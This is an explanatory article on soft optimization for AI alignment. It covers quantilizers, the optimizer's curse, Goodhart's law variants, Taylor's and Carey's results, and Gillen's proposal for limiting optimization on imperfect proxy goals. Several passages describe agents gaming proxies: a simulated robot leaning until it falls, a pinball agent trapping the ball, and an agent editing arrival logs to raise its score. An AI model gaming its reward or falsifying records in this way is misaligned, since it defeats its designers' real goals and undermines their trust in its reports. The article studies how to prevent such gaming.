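# Soft optimization beyond quantilizers: what an agent must know about its proxy goal before it takes a high-scoring action

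## Why an agent with an imperfect goal might hold back

Soft optimization, also called mild optimization, is a family of methods for choosing actions when the score that ranks them is only roughly right. An agent using such a method prefers high scores to low ones but deliberately stops short of the highest score it can find. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers want, but the problem it addresses is older and arises wherever people make choices based on estimates.

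Suppose a delivery firm lets a program pick one route plan for its vans each morning. Each plan has a true utility V, which is how good the plan is by the firm's standards. These include time saved, driver safety, intact parcels and repeat customers, all combined for simplicity into one figure in minutes saved per day. The program cannot observe V, but it can use a map and a traffic forecast to compute a proxy utility U, an estimate of the minutes saved. The error is e = U − V, so a positive error means that U overstates the plan's true utility.

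In this example, the base distribution γ is the range of plans that the firm's experienced dispatchers would draw up by hand, each weighted by how often they would draw it up. The firm has years of records on such plans and knows that U tracks V fairly well among them. It knows much less about plans that no dispatcher would think of.

The obvious way to use the score is to take the plan with the highest U, which would be fine if e were zero for every plan.

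### Why the top score disappoints

Even if the program's score for each plan is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the winning plan's score will be too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Auction theorists already knew a related effect, the winner's curse. If every bidder bids an honest but noisy estimate of what an item is worth, the highest bid probably comes from someone who guessed too high.

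*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this three-line proof. Let a be the plan with the highest score and b the plan with the highest true utility, which may be the same plan.

1. U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b), because b is truly the best, so V(b) ≥ V(a).
2. U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b), because a has the top score, so U(a) ≥ U(b).
3. Now average over the noise, holding the true utilities fixed. The right-hand side of line 2 is the error on plan b, which averages zero. So the average of U(a) − V(a) is at least zero.

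The proof relies on an asymmetry between a and b. The true utilities alone determine which plan is b, so the noise in b's score is ordinary noise. But the noise helps determine which plan is a, and a plan with a lucky error is more likely to be the one selected. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

The highest-scoring plan can save much less time than its score predicts. Suppose ten plans would each save 60 minutes, and their scores follow a bell curve around 60 with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Smith and Winkler calculate that the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the firm would expect to save about 91 minutes but save only 60. The average excess is 0.56 standard deviations with two plans, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and about 3.2 with a thousand, growing more slowly as plans are added.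 A program that searched through more of these equally good plans would therefore tend to find a higher top score without saving any more time.

The gap shrinks when the options really differ in value. If three options are one standard deviation apart in true utility, the expected disappointment drops from 0.85 to 0.54, and the highest-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time. (The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; the original paper gave 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.) The gap also shrinks when the options share the same error. If a traffic forecast is equally over-optimistic for every route, the error doesn't favour any plan over another, and picking the highest-scoring plan adds no further bias.

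None of this is yet a reason to hold back. With the ten equal plans, the firm loses nothing by choosing the top-scoring one, but it shouldn't trust the 91-minute figure. A firm that wants accurate forecasts can use Bayesian reasoning to lower the scores, as Smith and Winkler recommend. This usually doesn't change the ranking when the errors are alike for every plan.

Picking the highest-scoring option can be worse than picking at random when an agent knows some options much less well than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the highest one belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten, because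 only the bad actions have estimates noisy enough to come out very high. The maximizer therefore averages about −$17 per choice, while an agent that picked at random would average −$5.

So maximizing an unbiased score can be worse than ignoring it. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat, because the agent looks only for large values of U, and these are concentrated where U overestimates most. Arbital adds that a more capable agent searches a larger space, which gives it more chances to find these overestimates.

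### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In alignment, a Goodhart effect occurs when selecting for high proxy scores makes the proxy and true utility diverge. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four kinds, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later set out more formally.

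- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for error, since a plan can reach the top by being good or by being overrated.
- Extremal: very high scores tend to occur in unusual conditions, where the agreement between score and value that people saw in ordinary conditions may not hold.
- Causal: score and value normally move together for some reason, and an agent that raises the score by another route, say by editing the log of arrival times, leaves the value where it was.
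- Adversarial: somebody with other aims learns what the score rewards and arranges for high scores to serve those aims, like a toll-road operator who feeds the map provider flattering travel times.

Soft optimization is mainly a response to the extremal kind. Suppose the map lists one mountain road with a travel time of zero minutes because someone left the field blank. Dispatchers hardly ever send a van that way, so the firm's records don't reveal the error, and the score looks like an excellent measure across ordinary plans. A program that searches every possible plan for the highest score will send the whole fleet over the mountain. Garrabrant makes the general point that because very high scores are rare in ordinary experience, they can coincide with terrible outcomes and barely lower the measured correlation between scores and outcomes.

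He also gives a cleaner mathematical example. Suppose U and V are positively correlated, with most points in a cloud around zero and none possible outside a large circle. An agent draws some points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. With more draws, both U and V improve at first. With enough draws, the chosen point ends up at the edge of the circle where U is as large as it can be and V is back at zero, so the agent would have got a higher V by stopping earlier.

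Regressional error does not always give an agent reason to hold back. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it "cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the highest scores. But when this is the only kind of error, Garrabrant advises taking the highest-scoring action anyway, because it is still a better bet than a lower-scoring one, even though its score will be an overestimate. This advice is sound when errors are alike for all actions and rarely extreme. It fails in Arbital's example, and it can fail when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values turn up more often than under any exponentially decaying distribution. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, objects that regressional error hardly seems to be what Goodhart's law was about. The objection has some force on the question of when to hold back, because when regressional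 errors are well behaved, the agent should lower its expectations but keep the same choice.

Restraint helps only a little against the other two kinds. Manheim and Garrabrant note that when acting on a proxy disturbs its causal link to the goal, extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones, so a more restrained agent may do less damage. But even modest edits to the arrival log change only the record, not the arrivals themselves. Garrabrant observes that adversaries can rig a few extreme cases more easily than all cases, which favours avoiding the extremes. However, an adversary who knows the agent's rule can target whatever range of scores the agent prefers.

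### Three ways to use a score

Soft optimization is any rule that uses the proxy to choose well but, by design, stops short of maximizing it. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's project plan for the AI Safety Camp (a research programme for newcomers to the field), describes the aim as balancing the benefits of optimizing against its risks. Kolb illustrates the risks with language models that write summaries. A second model, trained on human feedback, scored the summaries. Its scores matched human preferences imperfectly, especially on text unlike its training data, and hard optimization found summaries that the scoring model rated far too highly.

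Rules differ in how they stop short of maximizing the score. Suppose the program draws 1,000 plans from γ and ranks them by score, and three of them use the mountain road and so rank highest.

Maximizing takes the plan in first place, and the vans go over the mountain.

A second rule samples at random from everything that scores above a threshold. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed its best-known form, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer samples from γ restricted to the highest-scoring fraction q of its probability. With q at 10%, the program picks one of the top 100 plans at random and has a 3% chance of choosing the mountain road. Kolb points out that raising the threshold to the highest attainable score turns the rule into maximizing, while lowering it makes the choices more like ordinary draws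 from γ.

The third rule takes a percentile action, meaning the action at a fixed rank, and involves no chance once the actions are ranked. At the 99th percentile, the program takes the tenth-ranked plan. That plan never goes near the mountain, and it scores higher than nearly every plan the quantilizer might draw.

On these numbers, the percentile action looks clearly better than the quantilizer. In May 2023, Alex Altair asked on the online forum LessWrong why a quantilizer can still choose the most extreme actions if those are the dangerous ones. It could instead sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles. He also asked why the agent should sample at all when it could just take the 99th-percentile action.

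The best rule depends on where the faulty plans rank. If the faulty road in the example instead saves a believable amount of time, and the three faulty plans rank ninth, tenth and eleventh, the 99th-percentile rule is certain to pick a faulty plan, while the quantilizer's risk is still 3%. Cutting off the top ten leaves one faulty plan among the remaining ninety, so the risk is below 3% but no longer zero. An agent that knows the errors are concentrated at the top should cut off the top, but one that has no idea where they are has no reason to trust tenth place more than twentieth.

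Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied to Altair that a quantilizer assumes only that U and V are close on average under γ, and gets the highest worst-case value that this assumption allows. If the approximation instead gets worse faster towards the highest-scoring actions, excluding those actions can be best. If the agent knows how the errors and the true utilities are distributed, it can calculate the best percentile and should take the action there without randomizing. Gillen warned that this calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, particularly the distribution of V. He was also not fully satisfied with the worst-case explanation, and thought that the 99th-percentile action ought to be fine under slightly different assumptions.

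This was consistent with his proposal that January, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, that an agent should know how reliable its representation of the goal is and limit its optimization accordingly. (Gillen has since said that most of his writing from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. Those views do not affect the mathematical point that the choice rule depends on the assumption.) AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* takes a similar position on Altair's first suggestion. The cut would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer, but proving this would probably require many extra assumptions about the utility function, the distribution of actions, or both.

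What matters, then, is which assumptions an agent's designers can actually defend. They might know any of the following:

- how large the error is on average under γ, which is what the quantilizer relies on;
- some other limit on the error, such as a bound on its average square, which counts large mistakes more heavily;
- the whole distribution of the errors, and of the true utilities too;
- only how heavy the tails of those distributions are;
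- the true utility of a sample of actions, from having measured it;
- a set of candidate goals that includes the right one, or something close to it;
- a level of performance that is good enough, so that nothing above it is worth a risk.

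## What a quantilizer assumes, and why it randomizes

The quantilizer needs only the first item on that list, a limit on the average size of the error under γ. It picks at random because it doesn't use information about where the errors lie or what causes them.

### The rule and its cost bound

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by U, highest first, and adds up their probabilities under γ in that order until the total reaches q. It takes each action above this cut-off with probability equal to its γ-probability divided by q, and never takes an action below it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

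Suppose the dispatchers choose among four plans that score 90, 80, 70 and 60 minutes, with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. If q is 20%, the quantilizer samples from the top 20% of that probability, with 15 percentage points coming from the first two plans and 5 from the third. It therefore chooses the first three plans with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its average score is 80 minutes, compared with 66 for the dispatchers.

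No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. In other words, the density ratio never exceeds 1/q. This holds for the straddling action too, since the quantilizer uses only part of its probability. The safety argument needs nothing else. Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × the average cost under γ.

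The inequality would fail if some costs were negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses it. But nobody has to know what the cost is. As MIRI noted, the average cost of using a 10% quantilizer is at most ten times that of drawing from γ, and for a 1% quantilizer it is at most a hundred times. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

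Among rules with this protection, the quantilizer also gets the highest average score. The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose a policy promises an average cost of at most t times γ's, whatever the cost turns out to be. It cannot take any action more than t times as often as γ does, because a cost that fell on that action alone would break the promise.
2. Under this cap, the agent gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out. That is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

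### From an unknown cost to a bounded error

The cost bound doesn't determine which q to use. Gillen objected in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Taylor's second account of quantilizers, *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), avoids this problem by measuring the damage in the same units as the score.

Taylor treats U as an estimate of V and supposes designers know only that, on average under γ, U overrates actions by at most some small amount ε. An action's overrating is its error e if e is positive, and zero otherwise. The agent uses maximin, choosing the policy p that guarantees the highest average V even if an adversary sees p and then chooses the errors, subject only to the limit ε. We write r(a) for the density ratio p(a)/γ(a).

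1. The average overrating under the agent's policy is Σ p(a)·e(a), which equals Σ r(a)·γ(a)·e(a).
2. This is at most the largest ratio times Σ γ(a)·e(a), and so at most the largest ratio times ε.
3. The adversary can reach that maximum by putting all the error on the action with the largest ratio, which U then overrates by ε/γ(a).

So the agent can guarantee its average score minus ε times its largest density ratio. If it takes any action that γ never takes, it can guarantee nothing. For any given limit on the ratio, a quantilizer has the highest average score, so the maximin policy is always a quantilizer. Its guarantee is

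the average U over the top q, minus ε/q.

A smaller q raises both terms. Adding one more action to the pool helps as long as its score is higher than the current guarantee, so the best cut-off is where the next action's score equals the guarantee. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under γ and ε is 0.05, the best q is about 32% and the guarantee is 0.68. With ε at 0.005, the best q is 10% and the guarantee is 0.90. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which is worth zero, so it acts only when the guarantee is positive. In this example, it does nothing once ε reaches 0.5.

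### Why not one action, and why not cut off the top

We can test Altair's two suggestions on 1,000 equally likely actions, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an average overrating of at most 0.05. The adversary can then distribute up to 50 points of overrating among them.

| Rule | Largest density ratio | Average score | Worst average overrating | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 99th-percentile action | 1,000 | 0.99 | 50 | −49.01 |
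| A random draw from the top 10% | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A random draw from the 90th to 99th percentile | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.556 | 0.39 |
| A random draw from the top 32% | 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.156 | 0.68 |

The single action does badly because the adversary can put all 50 points on it. If the agent draws from the top 10% instead, it takes any given action only one time in a hundred, so the same 50 points do a hundredth of the damage on average. Gillen explained this to Altair as distribution shift, saying that always taking one action departs further from γ than sampling from a distribution that keeps γ's shape, so what designers know about the proxy under γ carries over less well.

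The problem also affects rules that look more cautious, such as maximizing a weighted sum of the score and a bonus for resembling human behaviour. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent following this rule still chooses a single action. If the actions form a continuum, so that each has zero probability under γ, its losses are unbounded.

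Cutting off the top 1% slightly lowers the average score. It also raises the largest ratio from 10 to 11.1, because only 90 actions now share the probability. An agent could keep the ratio at 10 by drawing from ranks 11 to 110, which would guarantee 0.44 instead of 0.45. This loss is small, though it would be larger if a few actions scored far above the rest. A designer with any real reason to distrust the top ten actions should accept it. The average-error assumption provides no such reason, because it allows the errors to be anywhere.

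A guaranteed value of −49 is impossible if designers know that V lies between 0 and 1. U can then overrate the 99th-percentile action by at most 0.99, so the guarantee for that action rises to zero, which is still much worse than the quantilizers' guarantees. Those stay the same. Against the top 10%, the adversary can still use up its 50 points by reducing V to zero for about half of the hundred actions. The best q also stays the same. The adversary's best reply is to lower the true utility of every action that scores above 0.68 to exactly 0.68, which uses up the whole allowance, keeps V within its bounds and prevents any policy from doing better.

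The figure of 50 is also unreliable because it depends on how finely the list divides the actions. If the list splits each plan into ten near-identical variants, the worst overrating of one plan rises to 500, though the vans and roads are the same, while the quantilizer's stays at 0.5. If near-identical plans have near-identical errors, the adversary can't overrate just one variant, but designers who know this know more about the errors than their average.

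The list also matters for rules that randomize. Tom Everitt and colleagues give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a study of agents whose reward signal is false in some situations. One action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, while many others lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. Two common randomizing rules are soft-max, which favours actions in proportion to how good they look, and ε-greedy, which takes the best-looking action but sometimes tries another at random. Agents using either rule spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state, because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that draws from a list of states, not actions, divides its time equally between the two states.

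### When the proxy can also underrate

To apply Taylor's proof, designers need a limit on the program's average overrating, counting underrated plans as zero. The average error can be smaller than this, because underrated plans offset overrated ones. Suppose the firm's records show that the program overrated half the dispatchers' plans by 30 minutes and underrated the other half by 30. The average error is zero, but the average overrating is 15 minutes.

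Carey worked out what follows when designers know only the first. In this framework, the designers limit the average error under γ to k, and overrating and underrating can cancel out. The best policy then depends on which kind of error can be large.

If U can overrate actions without limit but never underrates them by more than some amount c, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. That guarantee is lower than Taylor's unless c is zero, because the adversary can underrate some actions to offset overrating others more. With k at 0.05 and q at 10%, the worst average overrating is 0.5 when c is zero and 0.95 when c is 0.05.

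Suppose that U can underrate without limit but never overrates by more than c. Maximizing guarantees the top score minus c, and imitating γ guarantees the average score under γ minus k. Carey's proof shows that the adversary can limit any other policy to a weighted average of these two figures, so the agent should choose the policy with the higher guarantee and never quantilize. If the top score is 1, the average score is 0.5 and k is 0.05, the agent should maximize when c is 0.3 and imitate when c is 0.8. Quantilizing stayed best when V was between 0 and 1, even though overrating was also limited, because the adversary could not offset overrating some actions by underrating others.

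If neither kind of error has a limit, only pure imitation of γ guarantees a minimum expected result. Any other policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. The adversary can make the first action very bad and the second very good, in amounts that cancel out under γ, and so make the agent's expected result arbitrarily low.

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper showed a version of this last problem, in which quantilizers do poorly when the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Large harms and large benefits may balance out across everything people do, but an agent that changes how often each action is taken can keep the harms and lose the benefits. Quantilizers therefore seem best suited to narrow tasks, where a plan can turn out worse than expected but has little room to turn out better.

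### Carey's three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control problems, altering each so that the agent's score differed from its true performance.

- In Mountain Car-RR, a car sits in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish line quickly. The proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper-RR, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and travel forward. The proxy rewards it for leaning forward at the ankle.
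- In Video Pinball-RR, the proxy is the score in an Atari game. True performance is that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, a known trick for piling up points.

The base distribution came from people playing the games, with 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey kept the fraction q of attempts with the highest proxy scores and trained a neural network to copy them, using values of q from 50% down to 1%. A plain imitator copied all the attempts. A third kind of agent used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy score in each game.

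The reinforcement learners all got high proxy scores and low true performance. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball between the bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three games.

The quantilizers did less well against the imitators. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q barely did. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the reinforcement learners but not of imitation.

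The results also don't match the theory. Of the three, only Video Pinball has a proxy that never underrates, so a quantilizer has a guarantee there, yet quantilizing helped most in Hopper. Carey notes that the theorems assume access to γ, while the agents had only samples from it and copied them imperfectly. Sample sizes may explain part of the pattern, since the top 1% of the Hopper attempts is about 38 examples and the top 1% of the pinball games is only about four, which is very little to learn from. The experiments were small, with five training runs per setting, and the quantilizers in the first two games were tiny networks. They are good evidence that maximizing a bad proxy fails, but weak evidence that quantilizing beats copying people.

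### Choosing q badly

Even where the theory applies, a quantilizer can fail because its q is badly chosen. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, illustrated the possibilities by plotting clouds of actions by proxy score and cost. In the favourable case, most actions have a modest score and a low cost. A smaller group scores higher, still at low cost, and an even smaller group has the highest scores but very high costs. A good q includes most of the middle group.

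An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 equally likely plans, 900 are ordinary, with a score and a true utility of 0.5. Another 90 are good, with both at 0.9. The last ten score 1 but have a true utility of −1.

| q | Average score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 2% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

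At 50%, the quantilizer includes too many mediocre plans and barely improves on the dispatchers. At 1%, it picks only disasters. The score keeps rising down the table, so someone who watched only the score would see no reason to stop at 10%. *Embedded Agency* describes this danger as turning a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

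Designers who knew the average overrating would avoid this. The average here is 0.02, for which Taylor's formula selects a q of 10% and guarantees 0.71, exactly what the agent gets. But if they believed it was 0.0005, the formula would select a q of 1%. They could easily make this mistake. A firm that audited 100 plans drawn from γ would have a 37% chance of finding none of the ten bad ones, and would then conclude that its proxy was perfect. A quantilizer's designers most need to know about rare, large errors, which are also the hardest to estimate from ordinary records.

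In Armstrong's unfavourable case, plans can score high only by incurring a high cost, and no choice of q helps. If all 100 of the higher-scoring plans were worthless, a 10% quantilizer would average zero, while simple imitation would average 0.45. Armstrong attributes this to the designers' choice of a terrible proxy. A correct ε would at least reveal the problem, because the formula would then give a q of 100%, which means the agent should ignore the score.

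All of these calculations also assume that we already have a trusted distribution γ. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from. MIRI's example is a system built to cure cancer, which might lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness first. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this, but only if γ assigns that plan a suitably low probability.

### Is the adversary a fair model of error?

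Real errors don't usually come from an opponent who has studied the agent's policy. Gillen acknowledges that such a worst-case bound is usually loose, but thinks an optimizing agent needs it anyway. As q shrinks, the agent selects more strongly for actions that the proxy overrates, so the actual error should move towards the bound. In the extreme case of the 1,000 invented plans, the ten overrated plans have the highest scores, so at every q in the table they are in the pool and the actual error equals the bound.

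This is a good argument for fearing errors at the top of the ranking, but a weaker one for randomizing. Everitt and colleagues say that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were placed at random. They compare randomizing to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few orderings. Shuffling protects a user who can't assume that the list is in random order. In the same way, drawing at random from the high-reward states protects an agent when the corrupt states are the ones it would otherwise choose. They prove that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and high-reward states are common enough, a well-chosen reward threshold keeps the agent within about 0.06 per step of the best possible reward. Under the same conditions, ordinary reward-maximizing agents can lose almost all of that reward.

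For a percentile action, then, it matters whether the errors are related to the rank the agent picks. In the 1,000-action example, suppose that an overrated action is equally likely to be at any rank within the top 10%. The expected overrating of the tenth-ranked action is then at most 0.5, the same as for a random draw from the top 10%, but its score is 0.99 instead of 0.95. Taking it every time is therefore better on average. The adversary can produce the figure of 50 only by putting the whole error at rank ten because the agent chose rank ten, and it's hard to think of an ordinary cause that would do this. However, the same reasoning favours the top-ranked action even more, so an agent needs some further reason to stop at the 99th percentile, such as evidence that errors grow towards the top.

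Gillen had a similar difficulty with the adversary. One justification he offered Altair was that an agent maximizing U in effect maximizes true utility plus error, and that one can model this simply by letting an opponent choose the error within a known limit. He called this one possible story and asked people to look for alternatives. The story is incomplete because selecting actions by U favors errors that raise the score, while the adversary in Taylor's proof attacks the action with the largest density ratio, whatever its rank.

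In *AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, his team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp asks what an agent must know about the true utility function V for maximizing to be the wrong choice. They conclude that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about V should always maximize expected utility, so it doesn't need to assume an adversary or randomize. They doubt that a real agent could have such beliefs, because the actions that look best to it tend to be ones designers have little data about, where its choices depend heavily on prior assumptions that are hard to get right. On this view, assuming an adversary is a substitute for beliefs that nobody knows how to specify.

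Designers must still choose which adversary to assume. A commenter on Gillen's January post pointed out that almost every method of restraining an optimizer is the best reply to some adversary, so a method's being optimal in this sense is little reason to choose it. Taylor's adversary can assign an error of any size to any action, as long as the average error stays small. If designers can justify a tighter limit, such as one on the average squared error, the adversary is weaker and the optimal rule is different.

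## Other bounds on the error, and the choice rules they produce

A quantilizer treats all actions above its cut-off alike, even when designers know some of them far better than others. This follows from Taylor's assumption, which limits only the average overrating under γ. Designers who can justify a different limit can repeat her proof with it and get a different rule.

### Worked derivation: errors scaled by known noise

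Suppose the delivery firm knows where its map is unreliable. It gives each plan a noise scale s(a), which is 1 for plans on well-recorded roads and higher for the rest. If s(a) is 5, a 30-minute error counts as 6 minutes. The firm knows that |e(a)|/s(a) averages at most ε under γ. As before, p(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, and r(a) is the density ratio p(a)/γ(a).

1. The agent's average overrating is Σ p(a)·e(a), which equals Σ γ(a) · [e(a)/s(a)] · [r(a)·s(a)].
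2. This is at most ε times the largest value of r(a)·s(a).
3. The adversary reaches that maximum by putting all the error on the action where r(a)·s(a) is largest.

To keep r(a)·s(a) at or below a constant K for every action, the agent must take each action with probability at most K·γ(a)/s(a). It does best by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability first, then moving down the scores until the probabilities add up to one. The result is a quantilizer whose base distribution is γ(a)/s(a), rescaled to add up to one. The best cut-off score again equals the guarantee.

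Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under γ, ε is 0.05, and the noise scale is 5 for the top tenth of plans and 1 for the rest. The best policy then chooses among all the plans that score above 0.61. It picks the well-known plans in this pool 3.2 times as often as the dispatchers do, but the noisy top tenth only 0.64 times as often. The top tenth gets 6% of the probability, compared with 32% under Taylor's quantilizer.

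The new policy guarantees a true utility of 0.61, while Taylor's quantilizer now guarantees only 0.05. Dropping the top tenth and choosing the best cut-off for the rest guarantees 0.58. Altair's suggestion of cutting off the top is therefore nearly right here, and it becomes exactly right as the noise scale at the top grows without limit.

The rule depends on accurate noise scales. If the firm gives the mountain road a scale of 1 because nobody noticed the blank field, the agent will favour that road like any other high-scoring plan. The rule also does not make it safe to choose a single action, because the adversary can still put all the error on one well-known plan.

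### Worked derivation: a limit on squared error

Now suppose designers know that e(a)² averages at most ε² under γ, so the root-mean-square error is at most ε. One error of 10 minutes then uses as much of the adversary's allowance as a hundred errors of 1 minute on equally likely plans, so an adversary who concentrates the error on a few plans can cause less of it in total.

1. The agent's average overrating is Σ γ(a)·r(a)·e(a).
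2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The overrating is therefore at most ε times the square root of the average of r(a)² under γ.
3. That average is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of p from γ. The worst case is ε√(1 + χ²), which the adversary reaches by making each error proportional to the density ratio.

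The agent wants the highest average score minus ε√(1 + χ²). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one chosen action to another cannot help. This means that U(a) − β·r(a) must be the same number λ for every action the agent ever takes, where β stands for ε/√(1 + χ²). Solving for the policy gives

p(a) = γ(a)·(U(a) − λ)/β if U(a) is above λ, and zero otherwise.

The agent weights γ by how far each score exceeds a threshold λ. The term β·r(a) equals the adversary's error on action a, so every chosen action has a true utility of λ, which makes λ the guarantee as well. Designers find λ by looking for the level at which lowering every higher score to λ would use up the whole allowance of ε².

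When scores are evenly spread, this condition is (1 − λ)³/3 = ε². The table compares rules on 1,000 equally likely actions when ε is 0.05.

| Rule | Average score | Guaranteed V, average overrating at most 0.05 | Guaranteed V, root-mean-square error at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 99th-percentile action | 0.99 | −49.01 | −0.59 |
| A random draw from the 90th to 99th percentile | 0.945 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
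| A random draw from the top 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| A random draw from the top 14% | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| A random draw from the top 32% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Weights that rise from zero at a score of 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The average overrating never exceeds the root-mean-square error, so the squared limit is stricter, and the best available guarantee rises from 0.68 to 0.80. Almost all of this improvement comes from the stricter limit rather than the new rule, since a plain quantilizer with q at 14% guarantees a value within 0.01 of the best possible.

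The single action still has the worst guarantee, but a limit on the root-mean-square error improves it. An action that γ takes with probability γ(a) can now be overrated by at most ε/√γ(a), rather than the ε/γ(a) allowed by the average limit. If the root-mean-square error were 0.005, the 99th-percentile action would have a guarantee of 0.83, compared with 0.96 for the best rule. A firm with a proxy that accurate might reasonably accept the lower guarantee in exchange for a predictable choice.

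### Each limit has its own penalty

Each kind of limit on the error turns into its own measure of how far a policy has moved from γ.

| What designers know | Worst average overrating | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| No action has an error above c | c for every policy | Maximize U |
| The overrating averages at most ε under γ | ε × the largest density ratio | Quantilize |
| \|e\|/s averages at most ε under γ | ε × the largest value of density ratio times s | Quantilize, using γ/s as the base |
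| e² averages at most ε² under γ | ε√(1 + χ²) | Weight γ by the score's excess over a threshold |
| exp(e/τ) averages at most exp(k) under γ | τ × (KL divergence + k) | Weight γ by exp(U/τ) |

The last row gives the KL penalty that developers commonly use when training language models. Its bound limits the average of the exponential of the error, so large errors must be very rare.

The first row shows why some agents can safely maximize. If no action is overrated by more than c, departing from γ does not increase the bound on the error. But designers rarely have evidence about actions that nobody takes.

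### Gillen's scheme

Gillen's January 2023 proposal assumes richer knowledge than any row of the table. His agent has a distribution over possible utility functions and a measurement of how reliable that distribution is. The scheme has five steps.

1. A learning algorithm uses examples, such as tasks that people performed and rated, to produce a distribution φ over utility functions. For any policy, φ gives a probability density for its true utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The density is narrow for familiar policies and wide for unfamiliar ones.
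2. Designers test φ on policies drawn from γ that the algorithm has not seen. For each one they compute a log score, which is minus the logarithm of the density that φ gave to the true utility. A high log score means φ gave the truth a low density. From these results they derive a generalization bound, a number B that the average log score under γ almost certainly doesn't exceed.
3. They work out how much worse the log score could get under the agent's own distribution p. The quantilizer's cost bound answers this, but it needs a cost that is never negative, so they first add a constant C, the highest log density that φ gives to any utility. If the largest density ratio is 1/q, the log score plus C averages at most (B + C)/q under p.
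4. They collect every utility function that satisfies this inequality. If B is correct, the true one is in the set.
5. For each possible p, they find the utility function in its set that makes p look worst, and they choose the p whose worst case is best.

Gillen tried this on a toy problem with 40 policies, using an artificial φ that gave each policy a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. He set the bound at more than ten times the actual average loss because theoretical bounds can be about that loose. For example, one such bound gives an upper limit of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose true error is estimated at 1.8%.

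As the agent's knowledge improved, the q of the best policy fell from 0.63 to 0.36, then to 0.1 and 0.02. The largest density ratio therefore rose from about 1.6 to 50. Since q followed from φ and B, nobody had to pick it by hand.

Some of the resulting policies were exact quantilizers, but others left out the highest-scoring policies. A commenter offered an explanation that Gillen accepted. If a policy distribution gives some policies less than the maximum density ratio, the agent can move probability to them from lower-valued policies without changing q, and so without weakening its guarantee. The best distribution should therefore include each policy at the full ratio or leave it out. The agent chooses which policies to include by their worst plausible utility, not their expected utility. If φ leaves the utility of the top-scoring policies very uncertain, their worst plausible utility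 can be below that of policies in the middle, and the agent drops them.

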